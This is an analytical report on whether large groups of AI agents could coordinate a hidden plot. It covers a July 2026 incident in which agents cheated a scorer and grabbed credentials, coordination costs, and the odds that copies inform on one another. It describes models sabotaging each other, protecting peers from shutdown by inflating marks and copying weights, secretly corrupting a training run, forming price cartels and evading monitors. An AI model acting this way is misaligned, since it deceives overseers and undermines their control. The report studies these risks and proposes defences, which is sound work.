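An agent that only wants to pass a test has no reason to keep control of a server once it has a score, to protect the group from shutdown or to care who trains the next model. An agent that wants lasting power has reason to do all of these things, and above all to hide from humans. The agents in July put great effort into deceiving an automated scorer but only rarely seemed to think about deceiving people. Once Hugging Face appeared to have nothing to do with the test, the successor lost interest in it, which also suggests that access was a means of passing the test.

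Two-thirds of the sampled agents were interested in obtaining infrastructure or credentials that might be useful in general, and some helped the group in ways that could not improve their own results. Anderson argues that rogue groups may become more ambitious over time, because an AI with a larger goal needs allies more and so has more reason to recruit them. But Anderson calls the evidence from this incident mixed, since the group kept to the modest aim of beating its test.

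Cotra, one of the three investigators, was more pessimistic in a personal assessment published after the report, writing that the incident felt more than halfway from the simpler cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In Cotra's scenario, agents inside an AI company would first establish a hidden operation on its computers, then interfere with its monitoring and bring newer models into the group as the company handed them more of its work. Cotra expected leading agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, or by early 2027, but did not give that date for the takeover itself.

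"More than halfway" is an impression of how much worse the behaviour had become, and nobody has a scale for measuring it. The agents had shown that they could work in large numbers, carry projects beyond a single run and tamper with records, but not that they had a lasting aim that set them against people. Cotra acknowledges that they made little effort to be stealthy, but argues that they could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. On that reasoning, the missing part is a change of goal, which a test only of agents' ability to organize would not detect.

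## What it costs many agents to coordinate, with and without a director

Agents with the same goal still have to find out what information the others have and what they are doing. They do this mainly by exchanging messages, which use tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so an agent that reads hundreds of reports has less room for its own work. Agents also lose time when they wait for one another, duplicate each other's work or make conflicting changes.

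These losses can use up most of the benefit of a larger team. *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding*, a summary of lessons from the coding company Cursor, describes twenty agents that worked side by side without a director. They used locks, which let only one agent at a time change a shared resource. Agents holding a lock delayed the others, and some failed to release theirs, so the twenty achieved only as much as two or three. Cursor then let agents read freely and rejected a change if the resource had been modified since the agent read it. This was less fragile, but the agents began to avoid hard tasks and make small, safe edits. Separating planners from workers solved the problem, and hundreds of agents could then work on one project for weeks.

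### The arithmetic for 1,200 agents

The group that formed in July 2026 had about 1,200 members. If every agent in a group that size communicated with every other, there would be 1,200 × 1,199 ÷ 2 = 719,400 links. Doubling the group would roughly quadruple the number of links, to about 2.9 million.

A single director needs only 1,199 links, but it must read everything the workers report. If each worker sends 500 words, the director must read about 600,000 words before it can assign the next round of work, and the workers may have nothing to do in the meantime.

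On a shared board, one post can reach every agent, but every agent then has to read it. Suppose 1,200 agents post 63,000 messages, roughly the number on the main board in July. If every agent read every message, there would be about 76 million readings. At 100 tokens per message, each agent would read 6.3 million tokens. In practice, agents skip most of the board and risk missing messages they need.

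Adding layers of directors limits how many links each agent has. If no agent directs more than 11 others, 1,200 agents can be arranged with one director at the top, 11 below it, 121 below those and 1,067 workers at the bottom. This tree still has 1,199 links, but no agent has more than 12.

The tree also has drawbacks. About a ninth of the agents direct others instead of doing the work. A message between workers in different branches may have to pass through five directors. Each layer also shortens what it passes on. If the two layers between a worker and the top each leave out a fifth of what matters, the top director learns only 64% of it. If one of the eleven upper directors fails, about a hundred agents lose contact with the rest.

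Osmani's *The Code Agent Orchestra* describes a small tree of agents for writing software. The top agent briefs two leads, and each lead divides its part among two or three specialists. The top agent never sees the details, which gives it more room to think about the overall plan. But it can't catch a mistake that a lead leaves out of its report.

Agents may form a hierarchy even if nobody tells them to. In Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), 50 agents running GPT-6.1 Sol spent three hours in Minecraft with the single goal of building a thriving civilization. Ada, the agent listed first in their directory, became the leader. Others asked it for approval, and it wrote a plan for the whole colony. Another agent, Ines, kept the food records and approved withdrawals. The group sent about 5,900 messages.

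Busy agents save effort by asking the agent that already has an overview, and each question adds to that agent's overview. This would explain why being at the top of a list was enough to make Ada a director, much as inherited notes helped to make one in July. But relying on one agent's judgement can hurt the group. After many of the Minecraft agents died on the first night, the group became very cautious, although an agent that died lost little more than the items it was carrying. After the third night, Ada told the others to stop optional building and distant scouting and to wait in shelters until they received short tasks.

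### Experiments with small teams

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. They gave every arrangement the same instructions, tools and total computing budget, so each agent in a larger team had a smaller share of the computation. The nine models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results for four of the six sets of tasks show how much an arrangement's performance depends on the task.

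| Share of tasks completed | Single agent | Director and workers | Peers who discuss | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| Searching the web | 32% | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% | 56% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% | 17% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third studies its operations, but crafting is done one step at a time. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the material into place and crafted the wall. A team with a director assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting job was needed.

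Averaged over all six sets of tasks, peers succeeded 48% of the time, a single agent 47% and a team with a director 46%. A single agent took about 7 reasoning turns per task, compared with 26 for peers and 28 for a team with a director. Hybrid teams, which combined a director with direct contact between workers, took 44. So in groups this small, a director did not noticeably reduce the number of turns needed to coordinate.

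A director was more useful for catching mistakes. Kim and colleagues used the tokens in each team's records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. Relative to a single agent, errors multiplied by 17.2 among independent agents, 7.8 among peers and 4.4 in teams with a director. These figures do not compare the number of wrong answers, since the independent agents failed at 63% of their tasks and the single agent at 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. How much errors multiplied did not significantly predict success once the analysis accounted for other measures of coordination.

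Directors did help agents avoid leaving out facts that they had established earlier. Teams with a director left out such facts 8% of the time, compared with 11% for peers and 16 to 25% for agents working alone. Coordination problems, such as misread messages and disputes over who should do what, affected 12% of the work of hybrid teams, compared with 2% for teams with a director and 3% for peers.

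The most reliable finding was that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds at a task more than about 45% of the time. Better models will pass that threshold on more of today's tasks. This is consistent with Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, which warns that developers often use several agents where one would do better. But people with better models also attempt harder tasks, so large teams may still be worthwhile.

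In teams of up to nine agents, doubling the number of agents multiplied the number of turns by about 3.3. Kim and colleagues concluded that in teams of more than three or four, agents would have too few tokens left for reasoning. But this limit applies only when the token budget is fixed, and a company that is willing to pay for more tokens can keep adding agents.

Two later experiments also found that small teams quickly become inefficient. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested teams of up to five agents on coding tasks. When the experimenters assigned the work in advance, the teams' median speed was 1.36 times that of one agent. When the agents chose their own tasks, the figure was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than a single agent. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens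 in teams of about eight, but total use kept rising as the teams grew.

*DynaHMRC* (2026) tested groups of robots whose tasks changed as they worked. The robots did better overall when they planned their own actions and only occasionally consulted one another than when a central planner directed them, since each could respond to what was in front of it. In one case, the central planner misjudged how much the group had done, all the robots stood idle, and the group was slow to recover a missing object.

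### Larger groups at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two experiments with larger groups. In the first, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. They shared a forum, had identical instructions, and reviewed one another's findings. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a fixed section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

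That is about ten flaws per million tokens for the group and three for the independent agents, but the comparison overstates the difference because roughly half of the group's discoveries lay outside the core code that the independent agents were told to search. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The group's main advantage was its freedom to look wherever it expected to find the most flaws. Its members also built tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. In July, agents similarly used exploits that others had posted on the message board, which Anderson thinks made the attack more capable.

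The work in the second experiment was harder to divide. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Some groups received only general instructions to form teams, some had prescribed roles, and others had a chief executive whose assignments everyone had to accept. These instructions made little difference. All the games were bad, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much a director can help a group capable of the job.

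The choice of model mattered more. Agents proposed changes to the shared program, and these changes then had to be merged with everyone else's. In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but merged few of them, because many conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but did so by keeping to their own files and hardly working together. Only Sonnet 5 both shared code and merged most of its changes. Better coordination can therefore mean either that agents communicate well or that they avoid work that requires communication.

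### What identical copies save

People who fear that copies of an AI will act as a single agent often expect the copies to coordinate with almost no effort. Copies with the same goal don't need to bargain over it or pay one another to cooperate. They use words in the same way and can often guess what another copy would do. Members of a human team have to spend time agreeing on goals and incentives, settling what their words mean, and learning to predict one another.

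Copies can also agree quickly without a leader. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) randomly assigned each agent in a group one of two meaningless options. They then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it everyone's current choice and asked it to choose again. The prompts included no instruction to agree or to follow the majority, yet groups of agents running the more capable models often all settled on the same option.

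The outcome depended on how strongly a model tended to pick the more popular option. De Marzo and colleagues call the strength of this tendency the majority force, β. If *m* is the share of agents that favour the first option minus the share that favour the second, an agent picks the first with a probability of about ½[1 + tanh(β*m*)]. Suppose 60% of the group favours the first option, so *m* is 0.2. An agent then picks that option about 60% of the time if β is 1, and the majority doesn't grow, but if β is 3.75 the agent picks it 82% of the time and the majority keeps growing.

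Larger groups need a stronger force to become unanimous, about 3.5 for 1,000 agents, but for most models the force weakened as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated the size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the force was still well above the level needed for unanimity at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. These models are now old, and the limit rose steeply with capability, so current models can probably agree in larger groups.

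The agents in this experiment didn't have to gather information, because each automatically saw all the others' choices. If 1,000 agents each choose ten times, they read about ten million choices in total. That is manageable when each choice is one word, but not when it is a page of research. The task also had no right answer. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results did not show that agents could work together on complex tasks. They do suggest that a large group could settle on a leader, a name or a meeting place with little effort.

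The same tendency to choose alike wastes effort when agents should do different things. In one of Anthropic's early game-building runs, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of the program the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents that were free to build anything impressive mostly chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar problems, although they could have warned one another. The Minecraft agents cut down nearly every tree within reach in 90 seconds. Agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity sent it 2.4 million job requests in one run, and it accepted 117.

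Anthropic also tested directly whether copies share what they know. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and together these private facts pointed to the right one. A single agent given all the facts was nearly always right. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups running other models in 17 to 36%.

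Sharing the goal of finding the right answer was not enough for the four agents. They also had to recognize that their own information mattered, pass it on and persuade the others. Mythos 5's much higher score suggests that better models can greatly reduce this problem, but its groups still did worse than one well-informed agent.

Agents can share information in a way that people can't, because an operator can duplicate an agent in the middle of its work and the duplicate starts with everything the original had learned. But the two begin to learn different things once they take on different jobs. After that, according to Anthropic, telling another agent about a piece of work takes about as much effort as doing it.

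Future AIs might coordinate more easily. Kim and colleagues suggest that models could exchange their internal representations directly instead of turning them into text, as the fictional Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. This could make communication much faster and richer. Each copy would still have to work out which of a million discoveries mattered to its own task, unless the copies were so closely connected that they were one system, like Sable.

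The claim that copies coordinate with almost no effort is therefore right about agreeing on goals but, at least for current models, wrong about sharing information. In a takeover attempt, some tasks would be easier to divide among copies than others. Thousands of copies could search for security flaws with little contact, but they would need constant updates to carry out an operation in which each step depended on the last. The overhead of coordinating would limit a rogue group only if it were short of computing power or time.

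### How companies ran the large teams of 2026

Companies made much larger teams work by limiting what each agent had to read. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI divided its agents into groups, and agents could communicate only within their own group. The group that solved the problem had about 10,000 agents running at once and took 88 hours.

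OpenAI's staff supplied much of the direction. They gave groups different versions of the problem, so some tried to prove that the equations always behave well, and others tried to prove that they don't. When about 100 agents solved a related problem in roughly 50 hours, the staff gave that solution to the Navier–Stokes agents and moved agents from less promising problems to join them. The staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on, so agents could benefit from another group's work without reading its messages.

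The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. They evidently did most of their thinking between messages. If 10,000 agents had each read every message, that would have meant 27 billion readings. Even so, OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

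Anthropic's two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem show how a shared record can replace much of this communication. The theorem was already proved, but the agents had to write a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The first such proof, which Anthropic published in September 2026, took dozens of agents 11 days and about six billion tokens. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the team had done and stopped working together effectively.

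The solution was Prove2Me, a platform developed at Columbia University. It keeps a map that links every statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it, so an agent can look up which pieces are ready to work on. Its search function helps agents reuse earlier results instead of proving them again (DAPLab, 2026). A researcher occasionally set priorities, but agents did not need a director to tell them about every finished piece.

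For the second proof, Anthropic used one lead and 999 helpers (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). It told the lead to divide up the work and told the helpers to expect assignments from the lead. The agents also claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work in a shared database, so the lead did not have to relay every piece of information between helpers.

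Hardware also limited the size of the team. When agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, storage or processing power. Anthropic then gave each agent a separate virtual machine. The team of 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first team, and used a third as many tokens.

This is impressive evidence that a team with a director can grow to 1,000 agents, but it doesn't show how much the director contributed. The second team used a newer model and started with an outline of the proof and 47 results from the first proof. Mathematics in Lean is also unusually easy to divide among agents, because a computer can check each piece and other agents can then rely on it without asking how it was done.

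### Which tasks suit a director and which suit peers

A director is most useful when someone can divide the work in advance and has to combine the results, as in financial analysis. It can also prevent duplication among copies that would otherwise all choose the same job. The director does not have to be the most capable agent. Kim and colleagues tested teams with directors and found that strong workers under a weaker director did better than weaker workers under a strong one.

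Peers do better than a directed group when nobody knows in advance where the useful work is, or when conditions change faster than a director can follow. Searching the web, hunting for security flaws and controlling robots all fit this description. Peers also work well when they have a good shared record and can check each contribution with little effort. For a short task in which every step depends on the one before, a single agent is usually best.

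Very large jobs involve several kinds of work, so their organizers tend to mix centralized and distributed coordination. In the teams of 2026, a lead agent or staff directed the work, while agents exchanged detailed information within groups or through a database. A large rogue group would face similar pressures and might well adopt a similar mix.

Researchers could measure how much coordination effort teams save by using copies of one model. They would give teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents the same large project and the same total number of tokens. Some teams would consist of copies of one model, and others of equally capable models from different developers. Each kind of team would work under a single director, in layers, and as peers with a shared database. In half of the runs, every agent would start with all the relevant facts, and in the other half the facts would be divided among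 the agents.

If copies can coordinate with almost no effort, splitting the facts among them should hardly slow them down, and the work done per token should stay nearly level as their teams grow. If teams of copies and mixed teams lose efficiency at the same rate, sharing weights does little to reduce the effort of coordinating. Kim and colleagues took a first step toward testing this by mixing models in small teams. With a director, the mixed teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model, but they also contained weaker models, so the difference may have nothing to do with how well copies understand one another.

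## How likely it is that one of the AIs breaks ranks

A human conspiracy becomes harder to keep secret as it grows, because each new member might inform on the rest. If each member independently has a 1% chance of informing, a group of 10 has a 90% chance of keeping its secret, a group of 100 has a 37% chance, and a group of 1,000 has almost none. A plot involving a thousand AIs would therefore almost certainly leak if each AI decided independently. People roughly do, because they have different consciences, grudges and fears, but copies of one model may not.

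Informing threatens secrecy more than any other kind of defection. A group can often replace an agent that refuses to help, but a single report may alert people to the whole plan.

### What happens when AIs replace human helpers

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order or expose a plot. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing these people with AIs loyal to one person. In one of its scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with AIs that follow any legal instruction. With no human engineer there to report it, the chief executive could then order these AIs to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, until some of them controlled military robots and staged a coup.

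Forethought focuses mainly on people who seize power, but an AI that wanted power would benefit in the same way from a world with few human workers. A leader might also stage a coup with AIs that only pretended to be loyal, then lose power to them.

How likely an AI is to break ranks depends on what its developers train it to do. An army of AIs that reliably refused illegal orders would be harder to corrupt than a human army, because nobody could bribe or frighten its members one by one. But human soldiers decide partly independently whether to resist, while copies of an AI would tend to act alike, so nearly all of them would resist if the training worked and perhaps none would if it failed.

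### The chance that 1,200 agents all stay silent

The group that formed in July 2026 had 1,200 agents. If each agent in a group that size independently has a 1% chance of reporting the others, the chance that they all stay silent is 0.99^1200, or about six in a million. If they all make the same decision, as though they were a single agent, the chance of silence is 99%.

Real groups probably fall between these extremes. One way to model them is to let the chance of reporting vary with something the agents share, such as their training or the situation they face. Most situations might prompt almost no copies to report, while a few might prompt many. A beta distribution, a standard way to describe an uncertain probability, can represent this. Its two parameters, *a* and *b*, depend on the average chance of reporting, *p*, and the correlation between any two agents' decisions, *r*:

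*a* = *p*(1/*r* − 1) and *b* = (1 − *p*)(1/*r* − 1)

The chance that all *n* agents stay silent is then

P(silence) = B(*a*, *b* + *n*) / B(*a*, *b*)

where B is the beta function. A correlation of 0 means that the agents decide independently, and a correlation of 1 means that they always decide alike. If the average chance is 1% and the correlation is 0.1, learning that one agent has reported raises the chance that another would report from 1% to about 11%.

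| Correlation | Chance that all 1,200 agents stay silent, if the average chance of reporting is 1% | Highest average chance of reporting that fits the July record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0006% | 0.23% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 6.6% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 37% |
| 1 | 99% | 95% |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which a small experiment could easily miss, makes silence more than ten thousand times as likely as it would be among independent agents. The average number of reports is 12 in every row, but at higher correlations the reports are concentrated in a few groups and most groups produce none.

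Correlation also makes group size matter much less. Doubling the group to 2,400 agents reduces the chance of silence to about three in a hundred billion if the agents are independent, but only from 64% to 60% if the correlation is 0.1.

The last column of the table uses the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied, in which no agent alerted a human. For each correlation, it shows the highest average chance of reporting that would still leave at least a 5% chance of seeing no reports. If the agents were independent, they must have been very unlikely to report. If their correlation was 0.5, agents that would report more than a third of the time on average could still have made no reports, because they happened to be in a situation where they didn't.

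A single incident can't show which row is right, because all the agents were in much the same situation. Several things also discouraged reporting, such as the lack of an obvious way to reach a person. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI found most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board. That search would miss any agent that noticed the cheating elsewhere and stayed off the board.

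Anderson describes two sources of correlation besides shared weights. Agents can spread ideas to one another, and many agents can encounter the same trigger in a shared environment, such as an AI company's code. Both could affect agents from different developers. Unauthorized cooperation has occurred among Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's. During tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created.

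### Why copies might or might not protect one another

Copies of an AI that share a goal have little reason to inform on each other. Exposing a plan to achieve that goal would only make success less likely, and each copy can guess that the others would conclude the same.

A copy might also cooperate because its own choice is evidence about what the others will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses whether to cooperate or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both betray than if they both cooperate. Two copies in exactly the same situation will probably make the same choice, so a copy can expect that both will cooperate or both will betray, and it does better if both cooperate. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, since one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's.

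In July, some agents with the same task called each other "exact duplicates" and formed teams, though sharing solutions also helped each of them.

Anthropic's August 2026 experiments offer some evidence against the idea that similar reasoning leads to cooperation. Agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy, which led them to betray one another at the same moment and greatly reduced their rewards. The experiments did not directly test how models treat copies, because Anthropic does not report telling the agents that they were playing copies of themselves. A better test would be to tell some agents that their opponent was a copy and others that it was a different model or a person, then compare how often they cooperated.

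Copies with selfish goals might also turn on one another. Even copies that start with the same goal may diverge as they take on different tasks and accumulate different memories. For example, one copy might learn about a victim of the plan whom the others never encounter.

Conspirators also have to know whom they can trust. A message that appears to come from a copy might come from a human investigator. On the July board, agents could post under any name until some began to sign their messages. Wijk and colleagues found that one agent considered withholding a hacking method from the board, apparently because another agent might use it and then alert humans who could fix the flaw.

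A false member could do a lot of damage to a trusting group. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and the agent had to discover this from contradictions between the reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, but the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Human investigators might therefore find it easier to mislead a group of weaker models than a group of stronger ones.

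### When copies have conflicting instructions

To see what copies do when their interests clash, Anthropic told three agents running the same model to rewrite a program in three different languages. They had four hours, worked on the same server and did not know about one another at first. Anthropic repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another's work. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as the work of another agent. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the rest or never reached a settlement. But 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had won by force and then restored the others' access.

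In many of these truces, the agents apologized, removed their malicious code and asked a human to intervene. Conflict between copies can therefore lead them to involve people, which a conspiracy would need to avoid.

However, some copies of Mythos 5 settled the matter without human help by holding a contest to see which language made the program run best. The agent assigned to use Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losing agents accepted the result even though it meant abandoning their users' instructions. The ability to resolve conflicts peacefully is mostly welcome, but it also lets AIs make agreements that nobody authorized.

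AIs sometimes cooperate even when each would gain by breaking ranks. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell the same product, with each trying to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the experimenters removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Each could have won customers by undercutting the others, so the agents gave up an immediate gain to keep prices high.

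### Whether models protect other AIs from shutdown

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested whether eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, would protect another AI without being asked. The same team's follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the scenarios in detail. In one, a model marks 20 answers from a second AI. The company's policy is to shut down any AI with a low score, and the answers are bad enough that honest marking would lead to a shutdown. In another, the model moves files from a server that will soon close. Its instructions are to leave behind anything last updated before 2025, which includes the second AI's weights.

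Names such as Gemini Agent 1 and Gemini Agent 2 show that the two AIs belong to the same family. The model also reads a record of how they behaved towards each other in earlier games, summarized as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

All eight models sometimes protected the other AI by raising its marks, disabling the shutdown system or copying its weights to another server. Some behaved honestly only when they expected people to be watching. Potter and colleagues found rates of up to 99%, with more protection for AIs that had cooperated in the past. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights of a trusted AI in up to 97% of trials. Both figures are the highest in any condition, so typical rates were lower.

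Models also protected themselves differently when a second AI was present. Dietrich reports that Gemini 3 Flash interfered with its own shutdown in 2.3% of trials when it was alone, but in nearly all trials when another AI was present. These rates are uncertain, because attempts to repeat the tests on Gemini 3 Flash produced rates that differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points.

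The researchers suggested that models might be averse to harming other agents in general, or might show "something resembling AI solidarity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Evidence so far favours a general aversion. When other experimenters replaced the AI facing shutdown with a human employee facing dismissal, the models they tested protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI.

This difference matters for predicting defection. An AI that sided with other AIs would help hide their plot. An AI that disliked harm to anyone might refuse to shut down a copy but warn people if the copy planned to hurt them. Claude Haiku 4.5 often objected openly to the task, calling the shutdown unethical and saying the other AI deserved an appeal. Dietrich points out that open refusal, unlike secret sabotage, at least lets people reconsider their instructions.

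### Sabotaging other agents and subverting rules together

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on both hostility and cooperation between AIs. Their "malicious competition" scenarios gave an agent a chance to undermine others for its own advantage. Their "cooperative subversion" scenarios involved several AIs getting around a restriction that one could not easily overcome alone. There were five scenarios of each kind, with 20 variations of each. A model failed a case only if it achieved the harmful goal and a monitoring AI missed it.

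Some models failed in each category. In one competition case, Gemini 3 Pro needed more memory and shut down another agent's program to get it. In one subversion case, MiniMax-M2.5 got an access token from a second agent by giving a false reason, then used the token to copy a database of passwords.

Huang and colleagues also tested the models separately for their motives, dangerous abilities and skill at evading monitors. Combined scores from these tests correlated with failure rates at 0.55 in the competition scenarios and 0.64 in the subversion scenarios, so they could help developers decide which models need closer attention. But the scenarios' instructions often pushed the models towards misconduct, so the failure rates measure how models respond to pressure and are weak evidence of how often they would plot or act as informants unprompted.

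The stolen token also shows that a rogue AI doesn't always need loyal partners. The second agent believed a false story rather than joining a conspiracy, and an agent can't report a plot it doesn't know about.

### Whether a director can trust its subagents and successors

A director can keep a plan secret by keeping most of its agents ignorant of it. Anderson describes a hacking group that divided an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. An AI director could do the same. Suppose only the director and 11 assistants understand what a group of 1,200 agents is really doing. If each agent who understands the plan independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that none of the 12 reports is 89%, compared with about six in a million if all 1,200 know. A leaderless group would find it harder to keep its members ignorant, because they need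 to see one another's work to coordinate.

The director also needs its subagents to obey. OpenAI believes that training models to work under an orchestrator helped make the July agents defer to one another. This kind of training would help a rogue director, but also anyone who could impersonate one. If investigators gained control of the director's account, its subagents might stop work or explain the plan when told to.

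Trusting successors is harder, since training a new model can change its goals. The secret loyalty in Forethought's scenario must survive every generation. If each handover has an independent 90% chance of preserving the loyalty, it has a 59% chance of surviving five handovers. A director could inspect each successor, but it would face the same problem as human developers in determining a model's goals. A model that expected a successor with different goals to replace it might expose the successor and bargain with people.

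Subagents that help to build a successor could also sabotage it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro was helping to train a model and put zeros in place of some of the numbers it was supposed to use. It let the run appear successful and disclosed the change only when asked directly. Several other models made unauthorized changes but disclosed them. If a rogue director's subagents behaved in these ways, they might secretly spoil its successor, or alert people by admitting what they had changed.

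### Encouraging AIs to report

The July agents' reasons for keeping quiet suggest some simple changes. Developers could give every agent a tool for contacting a person and tell it that reporting other AIs' misconduct is part of its job. They could also train agents on examples of an agent discovering a plot and reporting it, so that reporting does not depend on an instruction that a director could remove. Forethought also recommends that AIs doing AI research refuse to help anyone evade security or insert secret loyalties.

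If such measures raised the average chance of reporting from 1% to 10%, the chance that 1,200 agents all stayed silent would fall from 64% to about 1% at a correlation of 0.1. At a correlation of 0.5, it would fall only from 93% to 46%. The training might also increase the correlation, because every copy would learn the same rule with the same gaps. If the training examples all involved theft, for instance, every copy might fail to recognize a plot to falsify research.

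More reports would also mean more mistakes. If each agent sent a false report once in every 100 tasks, a group of 1,200 would send about 12 false reports each time every member completed a task. People might soon ignore the reports. Developers would therefore need to reward accurate reports, not just frequent ones.

Rewards could give AIs another reason to report a plot. Many competition authorities offer leniency to the first member of a cartel that confesses, which encourages each member to confess before the others do. A similar offer might work on copies of an AI that have selfish goals. Copies that all wanted the same change in the world would have no reason to race one another to confess, but they might accept an offer that served their shared goal better than a risky plot would. Both kinds of copies would have to believe that people would keep the promise. Rewards could also tempt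 an AI to invent a plot, or to encourage one and then report it.

Training AIs to compete may not stop them from protecting one another, because rivals can still collude when it is profitable. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude for business tasks and to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in a simulated market. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

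It may be safer if agents are less able to recognize each other. Dietrich proposes removing model names from work that AIs evaluate, because models seem more protective of AIs they know. This is easy to do, but Dietrich has not yet tested it, and it wouldn't help if a model protected every AI it encountered.

Using models from several developers could add independent informers, and Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one provider. The benefit depends on how likely each model is to report. Suppose the 1,200 agents came from three developers, and agents from the same developer always made the same decision, independently of the other developers' agents. If each developer's group had a 1% chance of reporting, the chance that no agent reported would still be 97%. If each group had a 30% chance, it would be 34%.

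### How to measure the correlation

Researchers could measure the correlation by placing copies of a model in situations where they discover other AIs plotting. They might use 50 scenarios with 100 copies in each, and give every copy a different job and memory, along with a working way to contact a person. The copies in this part of the test would not be able to communicate with each other.

The important measurement is how much the reporting rate varies between scenarios. In the beta model, the variance of the underlying rates is *rp*(1 − *p*). Suppose 10% of copies report on average. If they decide independently, almost every scenario will produce between 4 and 16 reports. If the correlation is 0.5, the underlying rate will be below 1% in about 60% of scenarios and above 30% in about one in eight. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from a single scenario, however many copies they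 run in it.

Researchers could then let the copies talk, to see whether a doubter persuades the others or gives in to them. They could also replace some copies with models from other developers. The follow-up study of peer preservation already varies whether the AI facing shutdown belongs to the model's own family, and a test of reporting could vary the plotters' family in the same way.

The test scenarios would have to include plots that benefit the AI that discovers them, because an AI that reports a rival's theft might still keep quiet about a plan that would help it achieve its own goal. The AIs would also need to believe the situation was real, since an AI that suspects a test may report a plot only because it expects people to be watching.

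## What overseers can see in each arrangement

If no AI reports a plot, people have to find it themselves, and they can look at what the AIs write, how they use their machines and what goes wrong as a result. Monitoring of AI agents relies heavily on transcripts, which record an agent's actions and often the reasoning it wrote before each one.

| Arrangement | Where the evidence is likely to be | What could keep people from seeing it |
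|---|---|---|
| One system in one data centre | Its reasoning and its use of the machines | Reasoning that is misleading or unreadable |
| One system directing many copies | The director's reasoning and the orders it sends | Orders that look harmless one at a time |
| Loosely coordinated copies of one model | Messages, shared files and repeated behaviour | Too many records to read |
| Agents built on different developers' models | Messages and contacts between companies' systems | Each company holds only part of the record |
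| Many AIs with no common plan | Effects on markets, institutions and infrastructure | There are no orders or messages to find |

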